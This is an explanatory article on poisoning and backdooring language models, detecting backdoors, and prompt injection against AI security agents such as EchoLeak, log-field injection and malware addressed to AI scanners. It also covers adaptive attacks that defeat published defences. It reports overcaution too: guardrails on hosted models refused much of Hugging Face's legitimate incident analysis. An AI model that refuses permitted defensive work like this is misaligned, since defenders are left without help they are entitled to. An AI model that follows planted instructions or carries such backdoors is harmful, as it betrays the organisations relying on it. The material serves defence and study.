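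where $q$ is the probability of each token given the prompt $p$ and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers took 300 text excerpts, let the models continue them with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

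The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on $20 \times 13$ billion $= 260$ billion tokens, and the poisoned share was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016 \text{ per cent.}$$

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent, about 22 times as much, yet the attack worked no better.

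Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, although an attacker could put the trigger on a website to make models unusable when they read the page. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, without further fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier work found it harder to plant more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models.

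In a separate experiment that came closer to real harm, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

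ExecutiveGov, a trade site for American government contractors, omits some of the result's conditions when it reports that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. The models the researchers trained from scratch had at most 13 billion weights, and the researchers put the documents directly into the training data.

### Why a number matters more than a percentage

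Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would mean about 7,100 documents of the length used here for the 600-million-weight model, and about 155,000 for the 13-billion-weight model. Larger models would then be harder to poison because they train on more text. If 250 documents are enough for both models, the larger one loses that protection, and its larger collection of training data gives the attacker more places to put them.

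Even billions of clean documents do little to weaken the poison's effect, probably because they don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. The attack needed more poisoned samples when they packed many into the same training step, so they suggest that a model must take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned text for the attack to work.

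In another test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers had taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The speed at which the backdoor weakened depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

### Getting poisoned text into the training data

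According to Anthropic, getting a chosen page into a training collection is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments under web articles. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They replaced existing comments with their own in copies of the pages and put these through the programs that prepare text for an open language model. The comment survived text extraction in 71.9 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training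 data is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13 per cent. To get 250 poisoned pages into the collection, an attacker would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with a program that posts automatically.

A set of 190,000 comments might not reproduce the 250-document attack, because the test comments averaged 37.5 words, far fewer than the poisoned documents, and were readable questions and answers instead of gibberish. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' test, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies and products. The researchers tested only one set of filters and, to avoid harming anyone, posted nothing on real websites. Online advertisements failed completely as a route because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

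People have already tried to influence AI models through the web. ExecutiveGov cites a report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. These citations don't prove that the propaganda got into any model's weights, because a chatbot with a search function can cite a page it has just found.

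### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues ran such a test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They built agents, which are language models that can act on a computer, in this case by writing commands for it to run. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a program from the attacker's web address and starts it. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

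The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to teach the models to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and solve tasks with commands. They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, as in prompt injection. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

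| Weights | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training hardly weakened the backdoor. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 per cent of prompts after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. This measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If every prompt had the same chance of success, about 8 per cent per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7 per cent. But an agent in daily use gives the attacker many attempts, and only one needs to succeed.

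Ordinary tests again did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

The wording of the poisoned documents strongly affected how well the attack worked. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the conversations had a success rate of only 3.2 per cent in the largest model, compared with 92.7 per cent for the prose. The prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like normal technical writing.

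Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens. The largest model then produced the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts when the rare characters were the trigger. Souly and colleagues had used a similar amount, 420,000 tokens, to produce gibberish reliably. A harmful command that has to survive later training therefore seems to need much more poison than gibberish does, although the 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run.

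Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They poisoned models with texts that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the added bias, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The type of poison may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used questions with answers, which are closer to the imitation conversations that also worked badly for Hu and colleagues. The added bias also had no trigger, so clean fine-tuning could change the same answers that the poison had changed. Neither study tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

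Training designed to make models safer can also fail to remove backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models in which researchers had planted backdoors. The backdoors survived fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better. More specialised methods have been more effective. One, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), interferes with a model's internal calculations during training and made removal more successful even when the defenders didn't know the trigger.

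### Searching a finished model

Most organisations that use a model never see its training data, so they would need to find a backdoor in the finished product. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on this problem. In its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, teams received models and had to tell the clean ones from the poisoned ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which searches for the backdoor's trigger, takes more computing time but was probably the most successful method in the programme.

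In its simplest form, trigger inversion looks for one addition $\tau$ that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong output $y'$:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(\tau + x_i),\, y'\big)$$

Designing an adversarial patch is almost the same problem, and patches exist for models that nobody has poisoned, so the search can raise a false alarm on a clean model. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans". They arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data, for example that cows always stand on grass. The defender also has to guess $y'$, which is manageable for a model with ten possible labels but not for one that can write any text.

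The teams did well on some language models, but their detectors' accuracy depended on how strong the backdoor was. Four teams' detectors had separated clean from poisoned models perfectly in a round where every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When testers gave them 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had made little difference. Missing the less reliable backdoors matters because an attacker who can make many attempts can succeed with a trigger that seldom works.

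Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner relies on the same memorisation that lets attackers extract private records. A poisoned model may reproduce parts of the poisoned examples, including the trigger, so the scanner collects strings that recur in such output and tests how they affect the model. According to TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it*, one sign of a backdoor is that the model concentrates on the trigger and its output becomes less random.

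*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves, which gives a scanner that relies on memorisation little to use.

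Their own method requires no memorised text. They take a second model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal calculations closely match those of the suspect. They then compare the two on new prompts:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\| h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ calculates for prompt $x$. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model can't learn the backdoor from them. A prompt that activates the backdoor should therefore produce a large difference. Prompts on related subjects should too, which can help an investigator find the trigger.

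The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by a score of this kind and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The ranking achieved 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order, and 0.40 for a reconstructed sleeper agent, compared with 0.17. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. An investigator whose collection had fewer prompts close to the trigger might do worse.

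Another approach is to monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which simple classifiers used the internal activations of sleeper agents to detect when they were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. But engineers can detect a trigger without knowing how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it.

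Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. Engineers can weaken a known backdoor, but they can't be certain they have removed all of it, and crude removal methods damage the model's normal performance.

### Model files, names and software packages

An attacker can also tamper with the model file a customer downloads, without touching the training data. Python's pickle format, which many developers have used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with its data. A program that opens the file carries out these instructions. If an attacker adds an instruction that installs malware, it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Formats such as safetensors avoid this problem because they store only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

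Attackers can also replace a model by taking over its publisher's name. Programs often fetch a model from a public website using the publisher's name and the model's name. If the publisher closes its account and the website lets someone else register the old name, that person can upload a different model at the same address. Every program that still uses the address will then fetch the new model. A customer can prevent this by keeping its own copy, or by recording the file's cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from its contents, and rejecting any file whose hash is different.

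AI programs also depend on many software packages from public registries. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a new version with malicious code, which reaches everyone who updates automatically. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a misspelt version of a popular package's name and waits for people to mistype it. Reese and colleagues warn that this can happen with training data too. They also list badly configured cloud services and insiders with legitimate access as risks.

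Malicious code in a package or a pickle file would do the same damage in a program without any AI, because it doesn't exploit anything the model has learned. Engineers can repair the damage in the usual way, by removing the code, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing every password and key it could have read. A poisoned model contains no malicious code to remove. If its publisher unknowingly trained it on poisoned text, the file is genuine, its digital signature is valid and a virus scanner finds nothing. The publisher has to find the poisoned documents and retrain the model, which may cost many millions of dollars for a large model.

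The two kinds of attack can overlap, because someone who can write to a weights file can plant a backdoor by changing the weights directly, without any training data. Comparing the file's hash with the publisher's would reveal the change if the attacker made it after publication.

### Commercial models on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to an ExecutiveGov article. The article promotes a defence technology conference and reports no poisoning on the platform, but it points out that companies train such models partly on public text. The Pentagon cannot easily check that text. If a supplier also withholds the model's weights, the Pentagon cannot run Microsoft's scanner or compare the model's internal calculations with those of another model, and has to rely on the supplier's own tests.

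Using several suppliers limits the damage from one compromised company but gives less protection against poisoned web pages. Graf and colleagues report that the web archive Common Crawl supplied 97 per cent of the documents in one large open training collection and all of those in two others. If commercial developers also draw on this archive, one poisoned page can reach several competing models.

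The file-path trigger is more worrying for armed forces. An attacker could choose a folder name, unit designation or form number that appears on military computers and hardly anywhere else. Soldiers would then activate the backdoor during normal work, without the attacker ever needing access to the network. A command that downloads a program would fail on a network without an internet connection, but one that deletes files would still work. Hu and colleagues did not test a file-deleting command, though they expect their method to work in principle for any fixed command.

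They recommend checking what an agent does, because any backdoor of this type ends in a command, whatever triggers it. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures protect less well against a model that only gives advice, because there is no command to block if it leaves a threat out of a summary.

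Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article by a US Army Reserve captain, calls for a verifiable chain of custody for the training data and weights of every model that the armed forces buy. Hashes and signatures can provide this for weights. The chain for web text can begin only when the developer downloads the page, so it doesn't show who wrote any comments on it.

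Armed forces have more control over data they collect themselves, but an enemy can influence that too. Suppose an army photographs enemy vehicles and retrains its recognition model every few days, as Moore of US Central Command recommended. The enemy paints a symbol on dozens of inflatable tanks and leaves them where drones will see them. Analysts correctly label the pictures as decoys, and the model learns to associate the symbol with decoys. The enemy then paints the symbol on real tanks so that the model will classify them as decoys. This attack doesn't require breaking into a computer or mislabelling a picture, and the model will still score well on any test set that contains no real tanks with the symbol.

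## Security assistants hijacked by the material they read

An AI agent that investigates intrusions reads log entries, emails and program code as it works, and on a network under attack the intruder has written some of them. This gives the attacker a faster route than poisoning a model, which requires planting data and waiting for someone to train on it. The agent may also be allowed to do things that an ordinary chatbot can't, such as search internal files, block network addresses or disable employees' accounts.

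### Why a log entry can act as an instruction

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026) explains that a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and every retrieved document as a single sequence of tokens. Unlike most software, the model has nothing in its architecture that separates instructions from the material it should only examine.

Let $s$ stand for the operator's instructions, $u$ for the analyst's question and $e$ for the evidence. The model chooses an action $a$, such as closing an alert, with probability

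$$q(a \mid s, u, e).$$

The intruder can't change the system prompt or the user's request, but he writes part of the material the assistant reads, and he looks for text that makes the assistant more likely to take the action he wants. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over anything in that material, which makes planted text less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that outsiders can fill in many of the fields in a security log. Visitors to a website choose the address they request and can change the browser name they send, and anyone who tries to log in chooses the user name. In most indirect prompt injection, attackers have to place their text in a document and hope that the victim's system retrieves it, but a security system records their text automatically. The request that attempts the break-in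 can also carry the sentence meant to hide it.

An intruder probing a company's web server for a flaw can put a sentence where the browser's name should be. The server logs the request. A monitoring program detects the probe, raises an alert and passes the nearby log entries to the agent. The agent's model processes the company's instructions, the alert and the intruder's sentence together. If the sentence looks like a note from a senior analyst who has already dealt with the matter, the model may classify the alert as harmless, and the software around it then closes the case.

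An agent that can act may do more damage. The model might request a block on the address of the company's own mail server, and the software would carry it out with the agent's rights, which the intruder never had. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind. Their paper, *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, also covers an attacker who wants the agent to leak the logs because they often contain passwords and internal addresses.

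### EchoLeak

The best-documented flaw of this type was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside the organisation could make Copilot leak this material. They called the flaw EchoLeak (catalogue number CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email contained instructions that read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's prompt-injection filter missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email together with internal documents. Copilot then followed the planted instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details out. Microsoft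 had blocked images from unknown websites, but the researchers got round this by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot was allowed to contact.

The attacker could obtain anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf. Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the employee didn't have to click on anything, but he did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. Many employees would do this in a normal working day, for example by asking for a summary of recent messages.

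Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that had used the flaw. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

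The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research function that arose when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the stolen data came from ChatGPT's own servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. A company that connects an outside assistant to its mail therefore can't rely on its own network logs to detect this kind of theft. ShadowLeak was fixed in August 2025.

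### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Malware writers have begun to put text in their programs for the language models that examine them. In June 2025 someone uploaded a half-finished program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The program contained a plain command to ignore earlier instructions and report that the file was clean. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the command failed against two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

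A package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, contained a similar message assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. The package appeared there in February 2024 and had 18,988 downloads by December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Koi Security had trained its detection program to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and the program flagged the package because of the message.

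In 2026 some attackers tried to stop the analysis altogether. One sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, began with text that looked like a request about weapons. Many commercial models have guardrails, separate safety filters that cut off an answer when the input or output looks dangerous. The attacker wanted the guardrail to end the analysis before anyone received a warning about the malicious code.

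This worked against some products. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every time, whether he used the chatbot, the programming interface or a coding agent. Gemini's blocked it only through the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen found the malware. In the blocked cases, the models had begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail deleted the answer. Cohen tested a single file, and suppliers can change their guardrails at any time.

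A refusal does no harm if the scanning software treats it as a missing result and passes the file to another tool or a person, but it is dangerous if the software assumes that a file with no warning is safe. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the trick threatens systems that send files to a language model first, but signatures and other conventional methods still work.

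State-aligned groups have used these methods too. ESET found text about nuclear weapons in a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes spyware for Apple computers that it attributes to a group aligned with North Korea. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages about full disks, expired logins and other failures, apparently meant to make an AI tool stop its analysis. Neither company reports whether the text worked on anyone's scanner. The spyware is still a warning, because the conventional scanners on VirusTotal had missed it when SentinelLABS published its analysis, and defenders might turn to a language model for files that those scanners miss.

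### When a hosted model refuses the evidence

A guardrail can also block an investigation when nobody has planted anything. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after AI agents broke into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in from a combination of several signals, with help from a language model that sorted its security alerts.

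To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, the staff then turned first to commercial models hosted by their suppliers. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the guardrails, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. The July disclosure doesn't name the models, but Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work".

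The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but it didn't compare the result with an investigation by people alone. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company, although some material had presumably already reached outside suppliers in the blocked requests.

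Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. A useful test would include real attack logs, since a model that answers ordinary security questions may still refuse to analyse them. But a company that downloads a model also risks a hidden backdoor that testing can't rule out. It could reduce that risk by running the model on an isolated machine and not allowing it to take actions.

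### How often planted text works in tests

Pandey and Bhujang measured how planted text affects OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in three common analyst tasks: classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. For each task, they wrote 200 artificial entries, including 120 that recorded attacks, and planted text in those 120. They tried four types of text: plain commands, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure and commands disguised as encoded data.

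The table gives the success rate of whichever type worked best. For classification, success means the model labelled an attack as benign. For summaries, it also includes leaving out the attack or playing it down, and for recommendations it means advising against any action.

| Countermeasure | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
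| Fields marked, suspicious words removed | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Fields marked, only fixed answers allowed | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that their strongest countermeasure reduced the average success rate of attacks from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent. That average includes plain and disguised commands, which almost always failed. An attacker who picked the most effective type of attack for each task would succeed about 68 per cent of the time without countermeasures and 30 per cent with fixed answers.

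The summaries are the most worrying result, because their errors are hard to notice. Imitating the log's structure caused errors in 96 per cent of them, but none contained an explicit verdict of "benign", so a program that checks for that verdict would not have flagged any of them.

The experiment also shows how quickly knowledge of these attacks goes out of date. The researchers had built a simulated analyst based on earlier publications, and it predicted that plain commands would succeed 92 per cent of the time in classification. The real model labelled none of the entries containing those commands benign. The main results are also limited because they come from one small model, artificial logs and an agent without tools.

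More capable models also have trouble when the planted text offers an explanation for the evidence. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly classified as malicious and added text presenting each one as part of a legitimate security product. Like the game strings that fooled Cylance, this text doesn't affect what the program does, but it works by giving the model an innocent explanation for suspicious functions. Legitimate security products also monitor processes and install themselves permanently.

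Gemini changed its verdict to "benign" for 30 of the 35 programs, although a plain command to do so had changed none. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never answered "benign", but they rated 71 and 43 per cent of the programs, respectively, as less than malicious, usually "suspicious". Choi and colleagues chose the programs based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have given some of them lower ratings even without the attack. A lower rating can still help an attacker if analysts look at the most serious cases first.

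The story worked less well when it didn't suit the program. With 40 malicious Linux files, many of which resembled malware for household devices, the attacker's success rate against Gemini fell to 40 per cent, and the other models gave a verdict below "malicious" less than 8 per cent of the time. The researchers did not run the altered programs to confirm that they still worked, but they had left the executable code unchanged.

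Choi and colleagues then warned Gemini that text inside a file might come from an attacker and that it should check any claims made there. "Benign" verdicts fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. The warning helped, but a scanner that still clears 43 per cent of the malware it had previously recognised is not safe to use alone.

Adding a second agent to check the first has produced similarly uneven results. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) tested a security-checking agent in a team of agents that write software. With GPT-4.1-mini as the checker, some attacks never succeeded, but the most effective attack got malicious code approved 71.95 per cent of the time. The same checker wrongly rejected fewer than 1 per cent of harmless programs.

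### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The expected harm from planted text depends on two things, how likely the model is to choose each action and how much damage that action would do:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{a \in A} q(a \mid s, u, e)\, h(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent and $h(a)$ is the damage from action $a$. Filters and warnings are meant to lower the probability of a harmful action. Designers can also remove actions from $A$ or make them less damaging, which limits the damage even when the model follows the planted text.

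Koutidis and colleagues used both approaches. Their filter uses a language model to check each message for attacks before passing it to the agent's main model, then checks that model's answer for confidential data. The filter detected 189 of 200 attacks (94.5 per cent), while the main model alone detected 25 per cent. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log entries.

These attacks were mostly requests for harmful content, taken from public test collections and placed inside log entries. Only ten used a fake system message, so we can infer little from the result about forged notes from colleagues or plausible cover stories. The attacks were also set in advance, and filters that pass such tests often fail when an attacker adapts to them.

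The filter raised the median time per message from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a harmless message required three calls to a language model instead of one. At these speeds, checking 10,000 log entries one after another would take about 39 hours instead of 52 minutes. When the researchers used a smaller model to decide which messages needed the full check, the median time fell to 0.18 seconds but the detection rate dropped to 58 per cent.

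The limits on the agent's actions apply whether or not the system recognises an attack. The agent can't write its own commands and can only choose from six types of action, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling an account, and supply the target. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right format and fills in a prepared command. A person can then approve or reject the command.

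In a trial with three simulated intrusions and 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six would have correctly blocked the attacker's address. One would have stopped a process, but it named an invalid target, so the software would have rejected it. In the other four, the agent proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled a stolen account. The researchers required approval for every action, so none took effect. Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes, so the trial is better evidence that the limits contain an agent that makes mistakes than that they contain a hijacked one.

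A permitted action can also do harm. The agent is allowed to block addresses, and a correctly written address may belong to the company's own mail server. A designer could add a list of machines that the agent may never block, but would have to keep it up to date. The restrictions also prevent the agent from doing some useful work. Koutidis and colleagues' agent can't install a security update or restore an earlier configuration, so someone has to add these tasks to the list of permitted actions or do them by hand.

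CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and elsewhere proposed in 2025, separates instructions from data more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools, and returns only values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and stops any step that would send a value somewhere the rules forbid. Text planted in a document can still make the second model return a false value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

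This suits an assistant that has to find an invoice and send it to the accounts department, because the steps are known from the start. An investigation is harder to plan, because an analyst may find an unfamiliar program in a log, look for it on other machines and discover a stolen account that nobody had mentioned. An agent that can't change its plan in response to such evidence is much less useful, but letting it do so gives the intruder back some influence over its actions.

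Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping emails from outside the company separate from Copilot's internal documents, and accept that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. An office assistant can often manage without these emails, but a security agent that ignored everything from outsiders could not investigate their attacks. Choi and colleagues propose a more practical separation for malware analysis. Ordinary software would verify a file's digital signature and report to the model whether the evidence supports the file's claimed origin. They did not measure how much this would help.

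Human approval also takes time. If an agent proposed actions at the rate seen in Koutidis and colleagues' trial, 1,000 alerts a day would produce about 760 requests, and an analyst taking one minute on each would need almost 13 hours. Relying on the agent's summary might be faster, but planted text affected summaries more than any other output in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. The analyst needs to see the original evidence, with any text written by outsiders clearly marked.

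The approval also has to arrive by a route the intruder can't use. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks, checks whether an agent will act when the only authorisation appears in untrusted material such as a log or support ticket. A designer can prevent this by making the software accept approval only from an authenticated person, whatever the model has read.

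### Army Cyber Command's agents

The US Army is deciding how much freedom to give its own agents. According to a MeriTalk (2026) report from a military conference on 12 October, the Army's Cyber Command began developing them in April 2026 under Task Force Lexington. The first agents covered a few roles, including data engineers and analysts who look for ways into enemy systems. The command has since mapped out agents for a complete Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, and is using agents to help run, defend and attack networks.

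Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that a person currently oversees all of the agents' work. Staff check the work every day, retrain agents where necessary and decide which tasks the agents might eventually do alone. These checks should reveal common mistakes, but a good record on ordinary traffic doesn't show how an agent will react to planted text it has never encountered. MeriTalk reports no results from tests with such text. Staff would need to test an agent with planted text, and keep changing that text, before its record could justify giving it more freedom.

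The Army also wants agents that respond without waiting for approval each time. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, said it expected to announce awards to two companies on 16 October under Project Griffin, after receiving more than 100 proposals. The planned system would detect malicious activity on Army networks and act against it within limits set by a human operator. Pugh argued that fear of the risks should not hold the Army back from adopting AI, because opponents will use it whatever rules the Army sets.

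Automatic responses are useful because an intruder can do a lot of damage while an analyst works through a queue. But the limits on these responses have to account for an enemy who deliberately provokes a permitted one. If the system may disconnect any computer that appears to be infected, an attacker could imitate an infection on a computer that a unit needs for an operation. The agent would be following its instructions, so the attacker would not have to hijack it.

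## Twelve countermeasures that passed their first tests and then failed

Koutidis and colleagues tested their filter for security logs only with attacks chosen in advance, but an intruder whose text is blocked can rewrite it and try again. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations measured how much difference this makes by attacking twelve countermeasures against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The designers of most of these countermeasures had reported that attacks almost never worked. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

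### Static and adaptive tests

In a static test, researchers use a fixed list of attacks, often from earlier papers. Let $S_i(a, D)$ be 1 if the text $a$ achieves the attacker's goal in test task $i$ despite the countermeasure $D$, and 0 if it doesn't. With one text $a_i$ from the list for each of $n$ tasks, the static attack success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(a_i, D).$$

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the countermeasure and then looks for a text that beats it. The adaptive success rate is

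$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} S_i(a, D),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every text that the attacker can try with his time and money. He can also try the texts on the list, so the adaptive rate can't be lower than the static one. It can be much higher, because designers can train a countermeasure on public attacks until it recognises all of them.

Repetition helps an attacker even if he learns nothing from his failures. If a countermeasure stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops 800 in a row is $0.99^{800}$, or about 0.03 per cent.

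### How the researchers looked for attacks

Nasr and colleagues chose countermeasures that cover four common approaches.

| Approach | Countermeasures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark which text to trust, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add wording optimised to prevent harmful answers |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
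| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a check that relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know |

Pandey and Bhujang's marking of untrusted log fields follows the same idea as Spotlighting.

Every attack followed a loop in which the attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the protected system, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One of them, a gradient method, calculates which changes to the text would make the answer the attacker wants more likely. It requires the model's weights, and the researchers used it only against RPO because it is still unreliable for text.

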